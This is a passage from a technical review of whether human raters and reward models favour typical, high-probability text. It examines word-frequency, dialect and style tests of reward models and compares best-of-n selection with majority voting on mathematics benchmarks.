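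Later papers tend to cite the finding without testing it again. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) calls the bias a "root cause" of mode collapse, a trained model's tendency to keep giving nearly the same output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) also cite it in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, but their results show that a lack of variety can have other causes, so repetitive output is weak evidence that raters are biased. They trained small models, without human preferences, on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. With limited training data, some models were less varied than the language they were learning and others were more varied.

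*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares human and model preferences using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. The study sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six language models first tested as judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human users did. However, perplexity was measured separately with each judging model, so it is not surprising that the models followed it more closely than people did. The study also does not control for correctness or estimate α. Still, it gives some reason to expect a stronger bias in preference data labelled by models than in data labelled by people.

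The result least favourable to the theory also concerns models. If preference data strongly favoured predictable text, one might expect a model trained on it to do the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini had versions of two families of 7-billion-parameter models, from base to fully trained, judge 200 pairs of short stories, with length held fixed. The stories the models wrote became more predictable with training, but on the best estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. With only ten writing prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair. Even that would be a small effect, but the result comes from only two model families, and neither the judges nor the task resembles the HelpSteer raters and their task.

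### Mere exposure and processing fluency

Zhang and colleagues draw on older psychology findings, mainly the mere-exposure effect and processing fluency, to explain why raters would prefer typical text. They did not test this explanation.

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In Robert Zajonc's 1968 experiments, people saw nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of men's faces, some more often than others. They guessed more positive meanings for the words and characters they had seen more often, and they expected to like the men with more familiar faces better.

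Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that it can affect judgments of truth. They gave people short statements that a town was in a particular country, printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the statements true when they were easy to read.

Neither experiment carries over directly to chatbot answers. Zajonc's participants saw the same item repeatedly, whereas a rater usually reads an answer for the first time. The answer's phrases and structure may be familiar, but a base model's log-probability measures how predictable they are from a huge body of text, not how often the rater has seen them.

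The fluency experiment is closer to what raters do, since they also judge whether statements are true, but its statements were easier to read because of the ink, whereas a chatbot's answer is easy to read mostly because of the writing. Someone who asks for a summary has good reason to prefer one that is easy to follow, so preferring fluent text is partly sound judgment. It becomes a bias when fluency makes a false statement seem true or a fresh idea seem worse than it is. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, similarly calls the influence of style in general "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference".

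An experiment could test whether raters prefer common phrasing itself by giving them versions of one answer that have the same content and clarity but differ in how common their phrasing is. The HelpSteer data can't isolate this preference, because any two answers in it may differ in many ways.

### The case that typical answers are often better

Flaws such as a garbled sentence, a sudden change of subject or a wrong name in a summary usually make an answer less probable under a base model, because the model was trained on text that people mostly wrote with some care. The HelpSteer answers were random samples from a single 2023 model, with an average correctness of 2.84 out of 4. The less typical answers probably include many mistakes and few original ideas.

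Direct measurements support this up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses with widely varying likelihoods on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with likelihood up to a certain level, then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. Earlier work had found that the most likely sentences tend to degenerate into repetition.

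Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They suggest that good text carries about as much information (negative log-probability) as natural language does on average. In their view, much more predictable text conveys too little information, and much less predictable text is also undesirable. They found preliminary support in quality ratings of human and machine writing across several tasks.

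If quality rises and then falls with predictability, the straight line that Zhang and colleagues fitted can't capture the whole relationship. Even raters who judged only quality would produce a positive α on answers mostly from the rising side and a negative α on answers mostly from the falling side. A single α from one model's answers to mostly practical prompts is therefore a poor guide to how people rate stories or jokes, where Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to do most harm.

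Crediting all of α to quality would be too generous to raters, because the fluency experiments show that ease of reading can mislead people. We don't know how much of the 0.57 reflects a deserved preference. Even the deserved part can lead a reward model to misjudge good answers. If untypical answers are worse on average because many are garbled, a model that learns to mark down untypical wording will also mark down the few good answers that use it.

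## Tests of whether reward models favour common text

Researchers can test whether reward models give lower scores to unusual text by scoring texts they have chosen. In these tests, many reward models score common words higher than rare ones, and most give scores that depend on the style or dialect of a text as well as its content. The effects are often small and are not all in the same direction. None of the tests compares a correct answer that its generator rarely gives with an equally good one that it gives often, though that comparison matters most for best-of-n.

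### Every word in the vocabulary

In the most exhaustive test, Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a single-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Nine of the models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest".

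They then used a published list of English word frequencies to test whether common words scored higher. The table shows how many of the ten models gave common words higher scores by a statistically significant margin.

| Question asks for | Frequency alone | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

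Controlling for sentiment is necessary because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones and are better answers to the "best" question. When the regression included ratings of each word's emotional value, eight of the ten significant results on that question were no longer significant. Sentiment could therefore explain most of the apparent frequency effect there. Some results may also have lost significance because the sample was smaller, if the control limited the analysis to words with a sentiment rating.

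The "worst" question gives better evidence because positive words are bad answers to it. If positive words are more common, sentiment should lower the scores of common words. Seven models still scored common words higher, and eight did so after the control.

These counts do not show how large the effect is, since even a small slope can be statistically significant when there are enough words. Common words may also be better answers for reasons other than sentiment. Rare words are often names or technical terms, few of which are sensible answers to any of the three questions.

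Some rare words scored highly. In the 2-billion-parameter model, which is built on Gemma, "felicity" came second with 4.47. "Sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, scored 4.22, just below "love" at 4.34 and above every form of "wonder" and "joy". A strict preference for frequent words could not produce this ranking. But "sonder" is weak evidence that the model recognises a good original answer, because it was among the few tokens, along with "depends" and "impossible", that scored highly on both the "best" and the "worst" question.

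Capitalisation gives a similar hint, as this model and one built on Llama both scored "LOVE" above "love", although the all-capitals form is surely rarer. Christian and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that fine-tuned chat models assign to the same replies. Very common tokens such as "The" and "A" tended to dominate those probabilities, but not the reward models' scores.

A word's associations can also outweigh its frequency. Ordinary words for minority groups appear near the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list, among slurs and words for violence. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. "Pathologist" is in the same part of the list, with almost the same score as "killers".

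### What base models pass on

Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit the frequency effect from the language models they are built on. A base model is trained to predict text, so it learns which words are probable. If some of this knowledge remains after preference training, a reward model could have a typicality bias even if human raters had none.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such a leak using two sets of words about values, one concerning individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and one concerning relationships, such as "love" and "family". They gave the same ten reward models 54 variants of the question. On the positive variants, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. The differences were moderate,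 with a Cohen's d (a difference divided by a standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. The pattern reversed on the negative variants.

The language models that these reward models were built on differ in the same way. On a subset of 82 nouns, Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively more probability to the achievement words and Gemma 2 2B to the relationship words, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. So when one base model gives a kind of word more probability than another does, the reward models built on it also tend to score that kind of word higher.

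To see how long the difference lasts, the researchers trained new reward models from the instruction-trained versions of these two language models, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the two became close only with roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after training on that many pairs.

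This is good evidence that a base model's probabilities influence reward scores, but it does not show that reward models favour common text. Both families learned from text in which "love" is a common word. Comparing the families on the same words cancels out whatever makes a word common in general or a good answer, leaving only the difference between the families. If that difference can persist through preference training, a shared bias towards probable text might too, but the experiments did not test this.

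Another part of the same study excludes rare answers by design. To find the words that best distinguish two language models, Christian and colleagues could have taken the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, p and q. This gave large values to junk tokens that neither model would ever use as a reply, so they weighted the logarithm by the average probability:

score of a token = ½(p + q) · log(q / p)

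With Gemma 2 2B as p and Llama 3.2 3B as q, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. The weighting makes the measure practical, but a word to which both models assign a very low probability gets a score close to zero, whatever the ratio.

Reward models can also favour whole answers from the model family they were built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had many reward models rank them. They could not make the eight answers equally good, so they compared how different reward models ranked the same ones. Reward models built on Llama placed Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and of Tulu, a family of models derived from Llama. The preference was statistically significant, but the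 researchers call it slight. It remained when they separated the reward models by training data, though reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more strongly.

In ordinary best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one generator, so a fixed bonus for that generator's answers would not affect which one is selected. But if the bonus grows with how typical an answer is of the generator, a reward model that shares the generator's base model would favour its most typical answers over its unusual ones. Malik and colleagues ranked only one answer per model, so their test cannot show whether this happens.

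### Familiar styles of writing

A measure of how characteristic a text is of a particular model appears in later work by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They used a panel of ten chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer and each model m, they calculated

s(m) = log-probability of the answer under m ÷ length of the answer in bytes

Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. From this they subtracted the median for the other nine models:

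Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the rest of the panel

A positive Δs(m) means that the answer is more predictable to m than it typically is to the other models. The researchers took 2,400 real conversation prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from a dataset of answers by 24 language models. They measured the rank correlation between Δs(m) and the reward over all 4,800 answers. A correlation of zero would mean that a reward model has no overall tendency to favour or penalise text that resembles m's.

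| Reward model | Average size of the ten correlations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.18 |

Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation in reward ranks that is associated with the style measure. That share is about 1% for a typical correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for the largest correlation in the table.

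Subtracting the median removes the effect of how common an answer is in general, so these figures should not be read as a penalty on rare text. Suppose a plain answer scores −0.4 under one model, with a median of −0.5 for the others, and an eccentric answer scores −1.4 with a median of −1.5. The second answer is far less predictable to all the models, but Δs is 0.1 for both. A reward model could mark down every eccentric answer without affecting this measure, provided that the same answers were unpredictable to all the models on the panel. Fein and colleagues subtracted the median because they wanted to study model-specific style, but s(m) itself is more relevant to typicality bias.

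Reward models also differ in which styles they score higher. Text in the style of Llama 2 scored lower than average with Skywork-Llama-8B but higher with DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model. All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of the same panel member, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though none is built on it. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with the style of its own base model, so this test does not show the lean that Malik and colleagues found. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training examples.

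Quality could also explain the correlations, because the answers came from models of very different ability and the test does not control for quality. If good answers tend to look more like Qwen2.5's writing than Llama 2's, a reward model that judged only quality would show some of the same correlations.

The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares answers to one prompt. A reward model might give higher scores on programming questions, where Qwen's predictions might also be relatively good. That would produce a correlation without affecting which answer best-of-n selects. In the same paper, on a set with 64 candidate answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length had an average size of 0.32 across the five reward models when the researchers pooled the prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. If style behaves like length, its effect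 on selection is smaller than the table suggests.

### Same content, different wording

A cleaner test would give a reward model the same answer in common and in uncommon wording. The nearest example is *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which compared how 17 reward models score White Mainstream English and African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used software rules to convert the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" African American Language is scarce in the preference data used to train reward models, so the converted text is probably unfamiliar to them.

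All 17 reward models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. If these are measured in standard deviations of the within-pair differences, and those differences are roughly normal, the mainstream version scored higher in about 67% to 85% of pairs. The mainstream version also scored higher on average when the prompt was in African American Language.

The result did not hold when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with translations into mainstream English. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language. Six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, and nine significantly preferred the African American Language version.

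The second set is less like a reward model's normal work because it has no prompts and consists largely of social media posts. In the first set, though, only the African American Language version had been converted by software, and speakers of the dialect rated social media posts converted by some of the same rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have given lower scores for awkward wording as well as for dialect. In most of the human-written pairs, the mainstream version was the translation. Together, the two sets suggest that reward models respond strongly to changes in wording, but not that they consistently penalise this dialect.

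Mire and colleagues also checked how often each reward model picked the better of two answers. Converting all the text to African American Language lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. The drop is modest compared with the difference in scores, partly because both answers were in the same dialect, so any penalty they shared cancelled out. A single answer in dialect among seven in mainstream English would receive the full penalty.

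Wording can have a large effect on scores even when it is common. Fein and colleagues compared plain statements of an answer with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this opening and the wrong one did not, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On one set of school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2 at the time, scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The phrase is common, so the penalty must come from the uncertainty it expresses. If a generator hedges more often when it gives one of its rarer answers, those answers would score lower even if the reward model had no typicality bias.

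The same researchers had a language model rewrite correct mathematics solutions at two to three times the length. A longer text usually has a lower probability as a whole, so a general penalty on improbable text should have lowered the scores of these versions. Accuracy fell from 81% to 56% with AllenAI-Llama-8B, but rose from 50% to 84% with DeBERTa.

### Choosing among equally correct answers

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

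Ties holds correctness fixed, as a test of typicality bias should, but its score does not depend on which correct answers the reward model ranks highest. A reward model that gave "red" 5.01, "indigo" 5.00 and every wrong answer 0 would score perfectly, yet best-of-n with that model would never return "indigo" if "red" was in the batch. A simple way to look for a bias towards common answers would be to compare the reward model's ranking of the correct answers with how often people or language models give them.

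Some of the scorers on the benchmark are general language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. When asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10, these judges often gave several answers the same rating. Ties can help rare answers. If the program breaks them at random, a rare answer with the top rating is as likely to be chosen as any other sample with that rating, and a very slight preference for typical text has no effect. A stronger preference could still lower the rare answer's rating.

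### Quality, rarity and the size of the effects

The tests that measure how common a text is are not the ones that control its quality.

| Test | Is quality held fixed? | Does it measure rarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Only sentiment | Yes, in English generally |
| Words about values | Yes, by comparing model families on the same words | No |
| Own base model's answers | Yes, by comparing reward models on the same answers | No |
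| Style of panel models | No | No, it subtracts general commonness |
| Dialect | Meaning roughly, naturalness no | No, but the dialect is scarce in training data |
| Ties | Correctness only | No |

Word frequency is the only direct measure of commonness in these tests, and it may not reflect how common a whole solution is. For example, a rare correct solution may consist entirely of common words.

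To see how much a small penalty would matter, suppose eight equally good answers have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them gets a fixed penalty for being unusual. Without the penalty, best-of-8 would return that answer 12.5% of the time.

| Penalty, in standard deviations | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% |
| 0.4 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2.2% |

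A correlation of 0.1, typical of the style test, roughly corresponds to the second row for an answer one standard deviation further from a favoured style than the rest. The effect sizes from the dialect study are not directly comparable, because two versions of one text usually get similar scores. The differences between them therefore vary less than the scores of separate answers, so an effect size of 1 in that study probably means a penalty well below 1 here.

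Even a small penalty has a greater effect in a larger batch. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the unusual answer's chance of selection by about a seventh among eight answers, and by more than a fifth among a hundred. This is because the winning score in a larger batch is further above the average, and a fixed penalty reduces the chance of reaching a higher score by a larger proportion.

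## Selection experiments on problems with known answers

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can check whether that answer was among the sampled answers and whether the selection rule chose it. Such experiments show that majority voting and best-of-n both miss many correct answers that the generator produced. Voting tends to do better than best-of-n when the correct answer is common, and worse when it is rare. This is evidence that the reward models tested do not penalize rare answers strongly, though they could still penalize them weakly.

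### The 2024 gap between coverage and selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested three selection rules on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generated 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The rules were majority voting, best-of-n with the reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain under any of the three rules was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

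The 10,000 samples included a correct answer for 126 of the 128 problems, but the selection rule returned a correct answer for 53. On many problems, only a small share of the samples was correct, sometimes 1% or less. A majority vote will usually miss correct answers this rare. A reward model could in principle pick them out, but accuracy with ArmoRM also stopped improving at around 100 samples.

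Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind 105 of the same model's correct answers to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. On the five problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Rare correct answers to these easy problems therefore usually had reasoning that a good scorer could recognise as sound, although 12 usable solutions to four problems are a small sample.

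Coverage on MATH is harder to interpret. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) used the same 128 problems to compare sampling from a model with guessing the most frequent answers in the MATH training set, using the same list of guesses for every problem. The first 1,000 guesses included the correct answer to 73% of the problems, compared with 97% for 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Ten samples plus 990 guesses reached 91%.

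Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer, and nine had faulty reasoning. A reward model that rejects such a solution is right about the reasoning, but the rejection counts as a failure in the experiment. Part of the gap on MATH may therefore consist of guesses that no scorer could be expected to pick. Faulty reasoning is probably less common among correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is a stronger model than Pythia-12B, but the hand check on GSM8K doesn't establish how common it is on MATH.

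### How often the most common answer is correct

With enough samples, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the model's most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured that share in a log of 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), sampled at temperature 0.8 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy rose to 45% by about 64 samples and then barely moved, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 88%.

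| Position of the correct answer | Share of problems | Does it win the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| In more than half of the samples | 20% | Yes |
| In fewer than half, but still the most common | 25% | Yes |
| In the batch, but less common than a wrong answer | 43% | No |
| Not in the batch | 12% | No |

More than half of the problems that voting solved were in the second row, where most samples were wrong but the errors were spread over many different answers. Requiring more than half of the samples to agree would have solved only the 20% in the first row.

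The gap between majority voting and coverage is smaller on easier problems. Bay and Yearick also analysed the GSM8K samples from the 2024 experiment, in which majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, voting reached 97%. It missed about four of the 128 problems, including the one with the wrong official answer.

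On hard problems, newer generators have also narrowed the gap between how often the majority vote is correct and how often at least one sample is correct (coverage). Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples per question, the vote was correct in 78.4% of cases and coverage was 87.7%. The gap was therefore about 9 percentage points, compared with about 42 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH with 100 samples. The problems and the number of samples differ, and more samples would have raised coverage for the newer models. Even so, the newer models gave the correct answer often enough to win most votes on questions that are hard even for talented students.

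A better selection rule could have corrected at most 43% of the wrong votes (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), because the other batches contained no correct answer. For the small Llama model, the share was nearly four out of five, partly because it had 256 attempts.

Ma and Zhang also measured coverage when only the five most frequent answers counted, and it dropped only slightly. So when the correct answer lost in these batches, it was seldom far down the list. With 16 samples, though, a single copy is often enough to put an answer in the top five.

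### What additional votes do

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested voting on planning workflows, where the model has to choose tools and put steps in order. When a wrong workflow beat an available correct one, drawing a new batch seldom changed the winner, which suggests that the errors were not mainly due to chance. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong workflow won again in another run on 24 of 25 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the best correct workflow came within two votes of the winner in only one of 18 cases.

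When GPT-4o-mini built its plans as a tree, the votes were less lopsided. The winning wrong workflow's average share fell from 68% to 41%, but a wrong workflow still won on 22 tasks. Many of these workflows had a valid structure but a subtle mistake in the choice of tool or in how one step depended on another, so it is not surprising that the model repeated it.

More votes also barely changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, reports accuracies of 64.1% for a single call, 64.0% for majorities of 7 samples, and 63.9% for majorities of 17. However, Shu counted a majority as correct only if more than half of its samples were correct. An ordinary vote would also get some problems right without a majority when the mistakes are scattered, as in the second row of the table above, so its accuracy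 might have improved more. On programming tasks, the same kind of majority that Shu used raised another model's accuracy from 68.3% with one sample to 72.9% with 7 and 73.8% with 25.

The total can stay flat even when results on individual problems change a lot. Suppose each problem has only two possible answers, and the model is correct 90% of the time on half of the problems and 40% of the time on the other half.

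| Votes | Easier half correct | Harder half correct | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 62.3% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% |

Accuracy rises slightly and then falls, because the gains on the easier half run out before the losses on the harder half do. Bay and Yearick cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that found the same pattern and traced it to the mix of easy and hard questions. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, accuracy over the whole benchmark levelled off without falling. As votes are added, accuracy provably falls to zero on any single problem whose most likely answer is wrong, but accuracy over a benchmark falls only if the losses on such problems outweigh the gains on others.

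### Voting against best-of-n

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules in the most detail. The researchers began with ten samples per problem on MATH-500, using four generators (Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B) and four reward models. For most generators, best-of-10 gained less than 5 percentage points over voting. With Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than voting whichever reward model they used. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, was far higher than the accuracy of either rule.

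The main experiments used only two generators and the two best reward models: Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores whole solutions, and Skywork-o1, a process reward model. The table shows the accuracy of voting and best-of-n with 32 samples at temperature 0.7.

| Generator | Problems | Voting | Best-of-32, whole-solution model | Best-of-32, process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 83% | 83% | 87% |
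| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | 31% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 91% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 57% | 47% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 16% | 18% | 23% |

Best-of-32 with the process model beat voting in five of the six comparisons. With the whole-solution model, it beat voting in two, tied in three and was 10 points behind in one. Small differences here mean little, because when Li and colleagues ran best-of-n with the process model five times on MATH using Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%.

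The totals combine large gains and losses. To separate them, the researchers sorted the questions into five levels by how many of ten samples were correct. Level 1 questions had nine or ten correct samples, and level 5 questions had one or none. Their main comparison by level used 32 samples per question. They also give exact figures for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 with 128 samples.

| Level | Questions | Voting | Best-of-128, whole-solution model | Best-of-128, process model |
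|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |

Best-of-n with the process model lost 40 questions that voting got right on the two easiest levels and gained 25 on the two hardest. With the whole-solution model, best-of-n lost fewer questions and answered 12 more correctly than voting overall.

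Part of this pattern follows from how the levels are defined. Voting is almost certain to succeed when nine out of ten samples are correct, so another rule can only match it or do worse, and it usually fails when at most one in ten is correct, so another rule can hardly do worse. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the difficulty ratings that come with MATH, which don't depend on any model's answers. On the easiest problems, voting scored 93%, the whole-solution model 86% and the process model 79%. On the hardest, the scores were 37%, 38% and 46%. Both models still did worse than voting on easy problems, but the whole-solution model's advantage on hard ones nearly disappeared.

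The experiments also included Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions step by step and explores the more promising branches further. With 32 rounds of search on each of 200 questions, choosing the final solution by vote again worked better on easy questions and choosing it by reward worked better on harder ones, so the pattern is not specific to independent sampling.

### The questions where correct answers are rare

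Level 5 is the closest of these groups to a test of rare correct answers. The next table shows how many level-5 questions each rule answered correctly on the three benchmarks, calculated from the published percentages. Qwen2.5-3B generated 128 samples per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32 on OlympiadBench.

| Benchmark | Level-5 questions | Voting | Best-of-n, whole-solution model | Best-of-n, process model |
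|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| MATH-500 | 133 | 7 | 23 | 29 |
| OlympiadBench | 130 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 325 | 10 | 36 | 57 |

Best-of-n found three to six times as many correct answers as voting. But voting is easy to beat on these questions. At most one of the ten samples used to sort each question was correct, so picking one of them at random would have succeeded on at most 32 of the 325 questions, up to three times as many as voting. The true figure is probably well below 32, because many of the questions had no correct sample among the ten.

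The process model's 57 is clearly better than chance, so it must have identified some rare correct solutions. The evidence is weaker for the whole-solution model, because 36 is not far above the most that random choice could achieve. Coverage within level 5 would make the result easier to judge, but Li and colleagues report it only for whole benchmarks. Finding 57 correct answers would be excellent if 60 were available, but not if 200 were.

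*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how hard selection is by testing reward models on pairs of answers. Four generators answered each prompt 32 times, and the test measured how often a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same generator. On MATH, ArmoRM did so in 71% of pairs, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B in 70%, and Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model tested, in 79%.

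Those rates are far too low for a reward model to reliably pick out one correct answer among a hundred. If correct and incorrect answers have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a rate of 71% means that correct answers score about 0.78 standard deviations higher on average. A single correct answer among 99 incorrect ones would then get the highest score only about 6% of the time, or about 10% of the time at a rate of 79%. Random choice would succeed 1% of the time, so the reward model does much better than chance but still nearly always picks a wrong answer. This happens because incorrect answers outnumber the correct one 99 to one, even though the calculation includes no penalty for rarity.

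On the programming part of the same benchmark, several reward models were close to chance or worse, with rates of 52% for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for internLM2-7B-Reward. Many best-of-n curves there fell as the number of samples increased, the overoptimisation that scoring errors can cause.

These reward models date from 2024, and evidence on newer ones is limited. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, trained a scorer with extra weight on wrong answers that win votes and correct answers that lose them. A rule that combined its scores with the number of samples that gave each answer beat voting in all six settings, by 0.17 to 6.67 percentage points with 32 samples. The researchers chose that rule by trying it on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

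### More samples and higher temperatures

If reward models make larger mistakes on unfamiliar answers, best-of-n should perform worse when a batch contains more of those answers. Li and colleagues increased the number of unfamiliar answers by drawing more samples and by raising the temperature.

The effect of more samples is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-3B and the whole-solution model on MATH, best-of-n scored 64% with 16 samples, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128, while voting stayed at 64% or 65%. The 4-point drop after 32 samples may be noise, because repeated runs with the process model varied by 9 points. In the comparison by level, best-of-128 scored 67.8% with apparently the same set-up.

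Li and colleagues also counted how often the chosen answer changed from correct to incorrect as the batch grew. This happened more often with larger batches, and more often with reward models than with voting. For some of the questions they examined individually, a new wrong answer had received the highest score and replaced a correct one. But changes from incorrect to correct matter just as much. A single new sample can change the best-of-n answer if it scores highest, but it rarely changes the result of a vote, so best-of-n should have more changes of both kinds.

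Temperature had a clearer effect. As it rose, best-of-n accuracy fell steadily for both generators, while voting accuracy and coverage stayed about the same until it exceeded 0.9. Wrong answers also tended to become more varied, as measured by their entropy across 16 samples on each of 200 questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the additional rare wrong answers caused the reward models to make mistakes.

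A simpler possible explanation is that a higher temperature usually makes each sample less likely to be correct. If the share of correct samples on a question falls from 90% to 70%, a majority vote over 32 samples will still almost always succeed, and the batch will still contain a correct answer. But if a reward model's scores were pure noise, the accuracy of its selections would fall from 90% to 70%. A real reward model does better than noise, but its accuracy should still fall somewhat, even if it treats rare and common answers alike.

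In tree search, too much variety also reduced accuracy. The best results came from five branches at each step and a depth of three or five steps, and wider trees did worse. The researchers interpret this the same way, but the number of wrong solutions and their rarity again increase together.

### Are rare wrong answers scored too highly?

Li and colleagues' main finding is that the wrong answers with the highest rewards are usually rare. For each question, they took the incorrect sample with the highest reward and counted how many samples in the batch gave the same final answer. On most questions the count was below 5. They call this an "inverse long-tail phenomenon" and suggest that reward models cannot score rare answers reliably because their training pairs contain few such answers.

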